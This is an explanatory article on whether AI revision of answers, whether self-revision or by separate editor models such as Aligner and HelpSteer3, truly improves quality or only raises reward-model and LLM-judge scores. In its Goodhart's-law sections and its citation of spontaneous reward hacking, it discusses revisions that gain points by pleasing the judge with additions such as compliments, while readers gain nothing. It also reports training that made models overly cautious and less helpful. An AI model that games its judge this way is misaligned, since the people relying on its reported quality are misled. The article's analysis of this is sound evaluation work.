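# Does AI revision of model outputs reliably improve quality as judged by reward models?

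## What revision is, and how reward models score it

In work on large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), revision means generating a new version of a finished answer with the old version as input. The model that wrote the answer can revise it (self-revision), or a separate editor model can. Developers revise answers before showing them to a user, and also in bulk to make training data for later models. In both cases, they need to know whether the new version is better. Asking people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and gives any answer a numerical score. Scores often rise after revision, but researchers disagree about how much of that rise reflects better answers.

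In an invented example, someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and a model drafts, "Wash the shirt with soap." A second model criticizes the draft for leaving out how soon to act and how warm the water should be. A third model receives the question, the draft and the critique, and writes: "Blot the stain straight away, rinse it from the back with cold water, rub in some detergent and wait half an hour before washing. Don't tumble-dry the shirt until the stain has gone, because heat sets it." A reward model scores the draft at 0.4 and the revision at 1.4.

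Most readers would agree with the reward model's score here. But the same model might give 1.6 to a version that also compliments the question and repeats its advice at the end, and few readers would appreciate those additions.

### The parts of a revision process

A revision process has up to five parts. A writer produces the draft. A critic produces a critique, which is written feedback to guide the rewrite. An editor produces the new version, a judge scores or compares the versions, and a rule determines which version to keep. One model can fill several roles, and some processes omit a role.

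*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model, without further training, to write an answer, give feedback on it and revise it. Each revision prompt included the question and all earlier versions and feedback. The loop ran for up to four rounds, or until the feedback contained a signal to stop. The process normally returned the last version without checking that it was better than the one before. For tasks such as inventing acronyms, where one quality could improve while another declined, the model also generated scores to help choose a version.

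*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used three separate 70-billion-parameter models to draft, critique and edit answers. The critic learned from feedback that human annotators had written on answers, and the editor learned from edits that another group had made in response to that feedback. The critic generated ten pieces of feedback for each draft. The system discarded any that called the draft perfectly helpful, since those gave the editor nothing to work on, and passed up to three of the rest to the editor. In larger runs, the editor produced as many as 16 versions of an answer, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring one.

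The number of revision rounds can change what an experiment measures. *ATLAS* (2026) tested a form of the Self-Refine loop that let the critic end it early. The critic accepted the first draft so often that on most questions the loop stopped after one call for feedback, with no revision. Results for that form therefore largely describe unrevised answers. The paper also tested a variant with a fixed number of rounds, which has the opposite problem of rewriting good drafts along with bad ones.

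Processes also differ in what information they give the editor. *RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark that grades answers against checklists, tests different amounts of feedback. In its self-refinement setting, the model gets no feedback and decides for itself whether to continue. In guided refinement it receives the checklist items that its last answer failed, and in a partly guided setting it receives only some of them. Other processes put the judge's verdict into the prompt. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model acted as both judge and author. As judge, it gave an essay written comments and scores from 1 to 10, and as author, it used both to rewrite the essay, repeating the process for five rewrites. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the verdict is just a phrase indicating whether the first attempt needs correcting or only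 rephrasing. An editor with the score in its prompt can try to raise that score directly, without any further training.

A revision system also needs a rule for keeping or rejecting revisions. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four: always keep the draft, always take the revision, predict from the draft whether revising it is worthwhile (a gate), or generate both versions and then choose. Only the gate can save compute by revising some drafts and not others, because choosing afterwards requires generating every revision. Choosing afterwards also requires a judge, which in practice is often the same judge that asked for the change. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for making training data, takes an answer that failed its scoring check, requests one rewrite aimed at the lowest-scoring dimension, and puts the result through the same check. *CriticGen* (2026)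 uses a single model to score an answer, diagnose its faults, suggest a repair and rewrite it, all under one rubric. These designs use little compute and are consistent, but a mistake in the judge's standard carries through the critique, the rewrite and the final check, because no step is independent enough to catch it.

### How a reward model gets its numbers

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. The training data are comparisons. For each prompt there are two answers, and an annotator has marked one as better. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the link from scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. With $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted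 probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

For the wine stain, the scores were 1.4 and 0.4, so the difference is 1. Since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%, so each further point adds less.

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer people chose. If the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31, and if it scores one point below, the penalty is 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this procedure logistic regression on reward differences. The penalty depends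 only on the difference between the two scores, which matters when interpreting them.

The penalty depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so training does not determine the overall level of each prompt's scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer about wine stains would not change the fit. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) writes this as $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+C(x)$, where $C(x)$ is any constant that depends only on the prompt. So a 1.4 for a laundry answer and a 0.9 for an answer about income tax do not show that the laundry answer is better. This limit comes from how people collect comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that no theory forbids asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts.

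Scores from different reward models are also hard to compare, because each model may add different constants to its scores. *Helping or Herding?* takes the median or minimum of several models' scores, which is meaningless if the models start from different levels. It therefore adds a term in training that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead shifted each reward model's scores after training so that the starting model's answers averaged zero.

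Reward models can differ in the size of a point as well as in where zero falls. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a noise scale. A one-point gap predicts a 62% preference for the higher-scoring answer when the noise scale is 2, and 88% when it is 0.5. The size of a point may also vary within one reward model. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts, then plotted the scores against the answers' ranks. The relation varied from prompt to prompt, which suggests that a one-point gain can move an answer past many others on one prompt and past few on another.

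*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much the prompt affects the scores of six reward models, half trained on pairs and half on absolute ratings. On one set of human-rated answers, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in the models' scores and practically none of the variation in the human ratings. Raw scores can still sometimes help compare answers to different prompts, although pairwise training does not guarantee this. On another set, where people rated the answers to some prompts higher overall, subtracting each prompt's typical score made the models' selections worse, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

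Comparing scores before and after revision avoids the worst of these problems. The same reward model scores the draft and the revision on the same prompt, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the arbitrary constant. An average gain over many prompts still combines points that represent different amounts of improvement.

Reward models are also usually trained on pairs of answers sampled separately, whereas revision produces a draft and an edited version of it, possibly after several rounds. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences exactly (suppose they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A), the best-fitting reward model depends on which answers the developers sampled. There is therefore no guarantee that a reward model fitted to first drafts will score heavily edited text well. Wang and colleagues trained a separate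 reward model on edits, using pairs that compared a good edit with either an unchanged copy of the draft or an edit that ignored the feedback. They used this model to train their editor, but used general-purpose judges to pick final answers.

### LLM judges, and which judge counts

The common alternative to a reward model is an LLM judge, an ordinary language model prompted to grade answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a typical prompt, which contains the user's question, two answers, criteria such as accuracy and depth, and instructions to give a short explanation and then choose one answer or declare a tie. The instructions also say to ignore the answers' length and order, since both are known to sway such judges. With other prompts, the judge grades a single answer.

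An LLM judge needs no preference data of its own, and a developer can change its standard by editing a paragraph. It can also explain its verdict, so the same model can serve as critic. Unlike a reward model's scores, however, its grades are generated text, and no formula fitted to people's choices converts the gap between an 8 and a 7 into a 73% preference. The grades are also coarse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two commercial models grade each answer ten times with a single digit and averaged the digits, but 27% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt still tied for one model and 36% for the other. An answer could easily get the same grade before and after a revision that changes two sentences.

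A judge's role in the process matters as much as its type. A proxy judge gives the score that the process tries to raise, either by showing that score to the editor or by keeping the highest-scoring version. A held-out judge plays no part in producing or selecting the revision. Pan and colleagues used both in their experiment. Their online judge wrote the feedback and scores that guided each rewrite. Their offline judge, the same model without the history of earlier rounds, graded the essays without influencing the rewrites. Human annotators with a background in the humanities also graded the essays, three per essay, and none of them saw two versions of the same essay.

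Collecting many human grades is expensive, so some experiments replace people with a gold reward, a score that the experimenters treat as true quality. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy judges on the labels. Aouad and colleagues used the same setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Researchers can then measure exactly how far a proxy judge's scores differ from the gold scores, at sample sizes too large for human graders. But the gold model is still a reward model, so this method can't detect any fault it shares with the proxy judge.

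### Three meanings of "reliably improves"

"Revision reliably improves answers" can mean that the proxy judge's average score goes up, that few individual answers get worse, or that held-out human readers prefer the revised versions. In the invented results below, for five answers with ten readers each, only the first is true.

| Answer | Score before | Score after | Change | Readers who prefer the revision (of 10) |
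|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 3.2 | +3.0 | 6 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.9 | +2.4 | 4 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 3 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 4 |
| E | 1.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 3 |
| All five | 0.82 | 1.72 | +0.90 | 20 of 50 |

The average score rises by 0.9, entirely because of two large gains. Three of the five answers lose points, and readers choose the revision only 40% of the time. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each row gives a predicted rate of 63%. A rule that kept a revision only when its score rose would keep A and B and discard the rest, so no score would fall. But the rule could not detect that readers prefer the draft of B.

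An average gain can hide the answers that revision made worse. In Zhang's tests on school mathematics problems, where correctness stands in for a judge's score, self-revision raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 17.4% to 43.0%. It repaired 381 wrong answers but spoiled 44 of the 230 right ones (19.1%). The gain was this large because the model had so few right answers to spoil. Zhang calculates the change in accuracy as the share of wrong drafts times the rate of repair, minus the share of right drafts times the rate of harm. At the same two rates, a model that started at 90% would lose about 14 points, and one that started at about 65% would break even. Some developers account for this harm in training. The scheme in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives its highest reward for repairing a wrong answer and its lowest for ruining a right one.

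People can also prefer revised answers overall even when revision makes a fair number of them worse. Wang and colleagues had annotators compare their full system's answers with the unaided writer's. On the 44 prompts with usable results, the system's answer was better 16 times, worse 7 times and about the same 21 times. The sample is small, but about one answer in six got worse. Whether this counts as reliable depends on the use. Someone who filters training data can tolerate some worse answers more easily than someone whose software sends every revision straight to a customer.

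Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a reward model that ranks ordinary answers well may still give misleading scores when a revision process writes and selects answers to get high scores.

Researchers hold three views on revision. The first is that it works, because faults are easier to find and fix in a finished answer than to avoid while writing it, and the higher scores mostly reflect real repairs. The second is that revision raises the score by adding features the judge happens to reward, while the answer becomes no better for readers, or worse. The third is that revision works only under certain conditions, above all when the feedback contains information the writer lacked.

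## The case for a separate editor that corrects another model's answers

Researchers who expect revision to work often argue that correcting an answer takes less ability than writing one. Someone who reads "Wash the shirt with soap" can add a warning about hot water without being able to explain stain removal from scratch. If the same holds for language models, a developer could train one small editor and use it to correct the answers of many larger models, including commercial ones that outsiders can query but not retrain. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, cites studies in which models failed to correct their own answers, which is one reason to use a separate model as the editor.

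### Why a small editor might be enough

Welleck, Lu and colleagues built an early trained corrector in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022). A generator writes a draft $y_0$ for prompt $x$, and the corrector turns it into a new version $y$, with optional feedback $f$. The probability that the pair of models ends up at $y$ is a sum over all the drafts it could have started from:

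$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{y_0} p_0(y_0\mid x)\;p_\theta(y\mid y_0,x,f)$$

According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), the motivation for a separate editor was that a strong model's failed answers are often nearly right. The model may leave out two required keywords, or choose the correct method for a math problem but skip a step. Starting over discards the parts that were right.

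The corrector needs no human-written corrections. The system generates drafts and candidate corrections, scores them all with a value function, and trains the corrector on pairs in which the correction outscored the draft. Welleck and colleagues found that adding the corrector improved on the generator alone, even when the corrector was much smaller. How far that result generalizes depends on the value function. A higher score means a real repair if the function checks whether a program gives the right output, but if the function is a reward model, the same procedure will train the corrector to produce whatever that model overrates.

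Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Aligners*, offered a mathematical reason why a small editor could suffice. They treat a model's internal representation of its answer as content plus style:

$$\varphi(x)=f(x)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\,T_k(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the content, each $T_k(x)$ is a style such as politeness, and $\theta_k$ is how strongly the model leans towards that style. Learning $f$ is hard because it includes everything the model has memorized. An editor gets the content from the draft, so it has to learn only the shift in style. In a simulation with 100 input variables, 500 examples were enough to learn the shift but not the whole function.

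The simulation is weak evidence for the argument, because Ngweta and colleagues designed the style shift to be simple. But the formula does show that the argument should hold for edits that require no new knowledge, such as making a brusque answer kinder. To correct a wrong date, an editor has to know the right one, and a small model usually knows less than a large one.

Ngweta and colleagues also trained real editors, of about 3 billion parameters or fewer, to make answers more ethical, factual or helpful. A classifier for each quality decided whether an answer needed that editor, so good drafts could pass unchanged. The combined system beat all their baselines, which included chat models of up to 70 billion parameters. However, the only judges were GPT-4 and PairRM, an open model that ranks answers, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the edits. In the simulation, chaining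 editors failed when two styles conflicted, because each editor undid the other's work and the answer never satisfied both classifiers.

### How Aligner learns to correct

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known editor of this kind in *Aligner*, which is separate work despite the similar title. They collected about 27,000 questions and had various open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to meet written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, leaving unchanged any that already did. Each training example therefore contained a question $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a corrected answer $y_c$.

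The editor, with weights $\phi$, receives the question and the original answer and learns to produce the correction. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\right]$$

where $\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)$ is the probability that the editor gives to the correction. This is ordinary fine-tuning with the draft added to the input, and no reward model takes part.

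Ji and colleagues justify the loss with an inequality. If $\pi(y_o\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model writes that draft, then the two models together produce the correction with probability

$$\pi'(y_c\mid x)\;\geq\;\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\;\pi(y_o\mid x)$$

because going through this draft is only one way to reach the correction. Suppose the original model writes the draft 10% of the time and the editor then gives the correction a probability of 0.5. The combined probability is at least 5%. Training the editor up to 0.8 raises that minimum to 8%.

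The guaranteed minimum is useful only if the original model could plausibly write the draft. GPT-4 will almost never write a draft that came from a weaker open model, so the guarantee is nearly useless for GPT-4. Only experiments can show whether an editor trained on some models' mistakes can fix another model's.

Before training the editor on corrections, Ji and colleagues warmed it up on question-answer-answer examples, where the right output was an exact copy of the draft, so it learned to copy drafts before learning when to change them. They tried using 2, 10, 20 and 50% of the data for the warm-up and found that it improved the final editor, though the best proportion was hard to determine.

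The trained editor seems to vary how much of an answer it changes. Ji and colleagues found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to correcting an answer rather than copying it. Adding or subtracting that direction moved the output between a plain copy and a heavy rewrite, and the amount of rewriting changed nearly linearly with the amount added ($R^2$ of about 0.93).

A separate editor takes relatively few resources to train. By one estimate, training a 70-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model itself to raise a reward model's score, takes 22.5 times the resources needed to train a 7-billion-parameter editor. However, the editor adds computation because a second model must run on every answer.

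### What a net win rate hides

Ji and colleagues report most of their results as net win rates. A judge compares each edited answer with its draft, and the formula subtracts losses from wins:

$$\omega=\frac{N_{\text{wins}}-N_{\text{losses}}}{N_{\text{wins}}+N_{\text{losses}}+N_{\text{ties}}}\times 100\%$$

The net win rate doesn't determine how many answers the editor made worse. Out of 100 answers, a net win rate of +30% could come from 30 wins and 70 ties, from 50 wins, 20 losses and 30 ties, or from 65 wins and 35 losses. In general, a net win rate of $\omega$ percent is compatible with any share of losses from zero to $(100-\omega)/2$ percent.

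For Aligner, the true share could well be towards the upper end, because GPT-4, the judge, was told to declare as few ties as possible. Exact copies of the draft should still have tied, so the net rate alone is not enough to work out the number of losses.

The same formula gives about +20% for the small human check in HelpSteer3, which split 16 to 7. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 9% of the time.

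### Where Aligner helped and where it did not

Ji and colleagues trained editors of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and attached each one, without further training, to 11 models. These ranged from Alpaca-7B, a small model with no safety training, to GPT-4 and Claude 2. The table gives net win rates averaged over all 11 models, except in the last row, which gives the average percentage gain in reliability on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

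| Quality and test set | 2B editor | 7B editor | 13B editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (replies to emotional messages) | +66.6% | +82.5% | +85.6% |
| Reasoning (dialogue summaries) | +36.4% | +55.2% | +59.8% |
| Helpfulness (BeaverTails) | +17.0% | +27.6% | +22.4% |
| Helpfulness (HarmfulQA) | +18.8% | +16.1% | +17.9% |
| Harmlessness (BeaverTails) | +19.7% | +21.2% | +24.5% |
| Harmlessness (HarmfulQA) | +23.4% | +26.4% | +27.4% |
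| Reliability (TruthfulQA) | +4.5% | +4.0% | +6.0% |

Ji and colleagues report in their abstract that the 7B editor improves helpfulness by an average of 68.9%, but that number is the mean of the empathy and reasoning rows. The two rows that measure helpfulness average 21.9%, which is the figure in their results section. The abstract's harmlessness figure, 23.8%, comes from the harmlessness rows.

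Even the 21.9% figure needs context, because BeaverTails and HarmfulQA consist of prompts on dangerous or offensive topics. Models with safety training often refuse such prompts outright, and much of Aligner's gain came from replacing bare refusals with safe, useful information. Claude 2 gained 69.4% in helpfulness on HarmfulQA, and without that result the 7B editor's average would drop from 16.1% to 10.8%.

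Only 6 of the 231 individual results are negative. Three are on TruthfulQA, where each editor made GPT-4's answers 0.2 to 1.2% less reliable. The other three are on HarmfulQA, where the 7B editor made answers less helpful, by 1.0% for Vicuna-33B, 5.7% for Llama2-7B-Chat and 6.6% for Llama2-70B-Chat.

This pattern fits the division between content and style fairly well. Small editors made replies much more sympathetic, even GPT-4's, but barely improved the accuracy of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Accuracy improved more for weaker models, by up to 16.9% for Alpaca-7B with the 13B editor.

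Ji and colleagues also compared Aligner, their 7B editor, with prompting each model to revise its own answer, using either a self-critique method or prompts from Constitutional AI (a method in which a model revises its answers according to written principles). Aligner had the best result in six of eight comparisons. When GPT-4 wrote the answers, however, self-critique improved helpfulness by 26.6% and the Constitutional AI prompts by 20.0%, compared with 17.5% for Aligner. Aligner improved the harmlessness of GPT-4's answers more, by 26.9%, compared with 15.3% for self-critique and 9.7% for the Constitutional AI prompts. A small editor may therefore help less when the writer is strong enough to criticize itself, although GPT-4 was the only such writer in the comparison.

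The way the answers were judged weakens all these results somewhat. GPT-4 had revised some of the training answers, so it may have favored edits that resembled its own writing. Ji and colleagues had human annotators check the verdicts, but only after GPT-4 had given its choice and detailed reasoning. Quality inspectors agreed with the annotators 82% of the time and with the research team 85% of the time. High agreement is easier to reach when everyone starts from the same verdict and reasoning, so these rates are no substitute for independent human judgments of the answers.

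Ji and colleagues also used Aligner's edits as training data. Training Alpaca-7B to imitate the edited answers improved its helpfulness by 14.0% and its harmlessness by 63.7%. RLHF, with each edited answer labeled as better than its draft, improved harmlessness by about as much (62.6%) but reduced helpfulness by 38.9%, so at least 39% of the model's answers became less helpful. Direct preference optimization, which trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model, reduced helpfulness by 51.3%.

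Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to cautious answers that contain little information. The drop isn't inevitable, since a larger model, Alpaca2-13B, gained 21.6% in helpfulness from RLHF on the same kind of labels, and each of three rounds of training on Aligner-corrected data made Alpaca2-7B more helpful. But even when an editor's answers are good enough for a model to imitate, labelling them as better than the unedited ones can be risky, because training on those labels can push a model much further in the direction of the edits than the editor went.

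### Learning from human edits

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained only on feedback and edits written by people. Over 7,000 annotators, who were not allowed to use language models, wrote feedback on 81,642 answers and edited 14,461. Answers went unedited if most annotators rated them perfectly helpful, because they needed no work, or not helpful at all, because they needed a complete rewrite.

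When Wang and colleagues trained an editor to imitate these edits, it returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. They suspect the training loss was responsible, because it counts every token (a word or piece of a word). Human editors had kept most of the original tokens, so the model could predict most of the target text correctly by copying the draft.

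Aligner's warm-up deliberately trained its editor to copy answers, but Wang and colleagues had to train their editor to stop copying. They used reinforcement learning with their reward model for edits, which had learned to rank good edits above unchanged copies. The editor then stopped returning answers unchanged, and the average answer grew from 2,284 to 2,614 characters. The effect on quality was small, as the table below shows.

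The results come from three benchmarks, all judged by versions of GPT-4. On MT Bench, the judge scores answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval, it compares answers to 805 mostly simple requests with a reference model's answers, and the results are adjusted for length. Arena Hard uses the same kind of comparison on 500 difficult prompts, over half of them about coding, but doesn't adjust for length. Each row shows a different way of revising answers written by the same model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct.

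| Setup | MT Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| Trained critic and trained editor | 9.16 | 62.8 | 87.0 | 2,614 |
| The same, before reinforcement learning | 9.12 | 64.4 | 86.4 | 2,284 |
| Trained critic, writer edits its own draft | 8.94 | 66.2 | 85.4 | 2,321 |
| Writer critiques and edits its own draft | 9.11 | 64.6 | 84.6 | 3,587 |
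| Trained editor with no critique | 9.14 | 67.4 | 84.5 | 2,534 |

The trained pair did best on Arena Hard and MT Bench, which supports using specialized models. On AlpacaEval it was the worst of the five revision methods. Wang and colleagues attribute this to question difficulty, since general polish can improve answers to simple questions but hard ones need specific criticism. That explanation is plausible, but the Arena Hard scores have margins of error of about ±1.5 points, so most of the differences between methods on that benchmark could be noise.

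The last row is the most relevant to Aligner, which also edits without a critique. In a community report that Ji and colleagues cite, the 2B Aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval score from 55.0 to 58.3. The critique-free editor in HelpSteer3 made a larger gain on that benchmark but scored slightly below the unedited drafts on Arena Hard. An editor of this kind may therefore score very well on easy requests without improving answers to hard ones.

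Wang and colleagues also tested whether small editors can improve a large model's answers. With an 8-billion-parameter critic and editor, the 70B writer's score fell from 85.0 to 83.9 on Arena Hard and from 8.98 to 8.76 on MT Bench, and improved only on AlpacaEval. An 8B writer got worse on all three. When the same 8B writer had a 70B critic and editor, its Arena Hard score rose from 18.3 to 34.0. Wang and colleagues did not give the small models the reinforcement learning stage, so the test may somewhat understate their ability, but it still counts against the general claim that correcting is easy enough for a small model. The results suggest that small editors can adjust tone and caution in a larger model's answers, but that difficult technical questions need an editor at least about as capable as the writer.

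### How much of 92.7 came from editing

HelpSteer3's best-known result is a score of 92.7 on Arena Hard, above DeepSeek R1's 92.3 and OpenAI o1-preview's 90.4 in March 2025. Wang and colleagues reached it by generating more drafts, more feedback and more edits. To get more useful feedback, they generated up to 64 comments per draft and ranked them by how many words such as "however", "lack" and "improve" they contained, since comments with those words tended to point out faults.

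| Setup | Arena Hard |
|---|---|
| One draft, unedited | 85.0 |
| One draft, edited once | 87.0 |
| Best of 16 drafts, unedited | 88.5 |
| One draft edited with 16 useful comments | 89.0 |
| One draft, best of 16 edits | 89.6 |
| 16 drafts, each edited, best edit kept | 90.2 |
| 8 drafts, 16 useful comments each, best edit kept | 91.0 |
| The same, with a newer model choosing the best edit | 92.7 |

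Using a reward model to choose among 16 unedited drafts raised the score to 88.5, which accounts for 3.5 of the 7.7 points between the first row and the last. The fairest test of editing is to compare this score with the full system's 91.0, because the two setups generate about the same amount of text. By that comparison, editing added about 2.5 points. The final 1.7 points came from a better selector, which Wang and colleagues brought in after finding that their original reward model did not always choose the best answer.

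Nemotron models from NVIDIA, where Wang and colleagues work, chose the edits, but a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored the chosen answers on Arena Hard. This makes the result more convincing than a rise in the Nemotron models' own scores would be. The separation was not quite complete, because Wang and colleagues used MT Bench, with another version of GPT-4 Turbo as judge, to choose which training checkpoints to keep.

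The human check compared the fully scaled system with a single unedited draft, so people may have preferred its answers because of the editing, the selection, or both. A comparison with the best of 16 unedited drafts would have separated the two effects.

As with Aligner, training models on the revised answers worked well. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on Arena Hard rose from 62.4 to 88.8 after this training, with no editor at test time. An 8B model's score rose from 18.3 to 55.5, though its answers became about two and a half times as long.

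### An editor trained on rewards and rated by people

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter editor on machine-generated rewards and then asked people about the results. The editor suggests changes that make arguments from online discussions more appropriate, such as removing insults or clarifying the reasoning, and the writer can accept or reject each one. Because people wrote these arguments, the study is only indirect evidence about revising model answers.

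The reward combines two quantities:

$$R=\alpha\,r_{\text{arg}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{edit}}$$

$r_{\text{edit}}$ is the share of suggested edits that pass three automatic checks: the sentence keeps its meaning, it stays fluent, and the pattern of additions and deletions resembles human editing. The system applies only the edits that pass, and $r_{\text{arg}}$ is a classifier's score for the appropriateness of the resulting argument. If 6 of 10 edits pass, the classifier gives 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the reward is 0.7.

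The checks on individual edits made a large difference. When Ziegenbein and colleagues rewarded appropriateness alone, the classifier rated 89.8% of the edited arguments appropriate, after rating all of them inappropriate before editing. But only 32% of the edits passed the three checks, and the arguments had moved far from their original wording. With the full reward, 67% of edits passed, and the classifier rated 42.2% of the arguments appropriate, barely more than the 40.4% for the same model before training. GPT-5, with only a prompt, reached 61.8% on both measures, so the specialized editor made edits more like a human's, but fewer of its arguments were rated appropriate.

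Three native English speakers rated 200 edit suggestions on a five-point scale. The trained editor scored slightly higher than the untrained model on all four qualities, but only the difference in fluency was statistically significant. For preserving meaning, for example, the scores were 4.41 and 4.29.

In another study, three raters compared revised versions of 100 arguments for overall quality. They ranked the version the trained editor had revised 11 times first in 82% of cases, and the version it had revised once first in 9%.

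Automatic measures had pointed to a drawback of those extra rounds. Each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed, but the small shifts added up, and Ziegenbein and colleagues concluded that the arguments drifted towards generic politeness and away from what their writers had meant. Raters judging overall quality still liked the result, though the people who wrote the arguments might not. The raters ranked only the revised versions, so the ranking can't show whether they preferred any of them to the original.

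## The case for a model that critiques and rewrites its own answers

A separate editor needs thousands of corrected answers to learn from. Supporters of self-revision think a capable model can often do without a separate editor, because it can spot faults in a finished answer that it didn't avoid while writing. A language model writes one token at a time and can't go back to change an earlier one, but once the draft is complete, it can read all of it and compare it with the question. Madaan and colleagues give the example of someone who knows how to be polite but types "Send me the data ASAP", then realizes how it sounds and rewrites it as a polite request.

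If models work the same way, a few prompts should be enough to improve an answer, with no new training. This requires the model to find the fault and fix it without damaging the rest of the answer.

### Taking the harm out of an answer

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used self-revision to make answers less harmful. They began with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. They then prompted it to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it replied that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Finally, they prompted it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advised against hacking. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision per prompt, each starting from the latest answer and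 using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

Three large preference models (another name for reward models), all trained on human comparisons, scored the drafts and revisions. One scored harmlessness, one helpfulness, and one a mixture of the two. The harmlessness and mixed scores rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. Some of that fall was intended, since people had written many of the prompts to draw out harmful content, and a helpful reply to such a prompt is often harmful.

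The rise in harmlessness is fairly good evidence, because the model that scored harmlessness had no influence on the revisions. But Bai and colleagues warn that preference-model scores become less calibrated at higher values, so a one-point gain near the top of the range predicts people's choices less reliably than a one-point gain lower down. This makes the scores for later revisions the most doubtful. When they read samples, they also found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of further revisions was harder to see.

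The human evidence is less direct because crowdworkers compared whole models, including one that Bai and colleagues had fine-tuned on the revisions. They judged it more harmless and less helpful than the helpful-only model, which matches the direction of the preference models' scores. However, the helpful-only model had gone through reinforcement learning, so the revisions may not explain the whole difference.

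Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique first. Small models got better harmlessness scores with a critique, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts. This weakens the argument that self-revision works because models can identify their own faults. The instruction to remove harmful content may explain much of the improvement, regardless of the critique's content.

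In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) reran the four-round loop on three newer models. In their manual tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash no longer gave harmful answers to openly harmful questions, so they used 1,000 adversarial prompts, which hide the harmful request. They compared the loop with their own one-round method. It sorts each prompt into one or more of five kinds of offense, such as fraud or discrimination, and asks the model to critique its answer against the matching articles of the French Penal Code. Two LLM judges decided whether each answer was harmful.

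| Model | Judge | Harmful drafts | Harmful after four Constitutional AI rounds | Harmful after one round with legal articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3% | 19.2% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-5 | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% | 42.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen 30B | GPT-5 | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
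| Qwen 30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% |

The Constitutional AI loop cut the share of harmful answers by 42 to 51 percentage points. The two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini, gave different shares, especially for Mistral, but both showed a large drop for every model. Gemini rated its own answers harmful more often than GPT-5 did, so there is no sign that it favored them.

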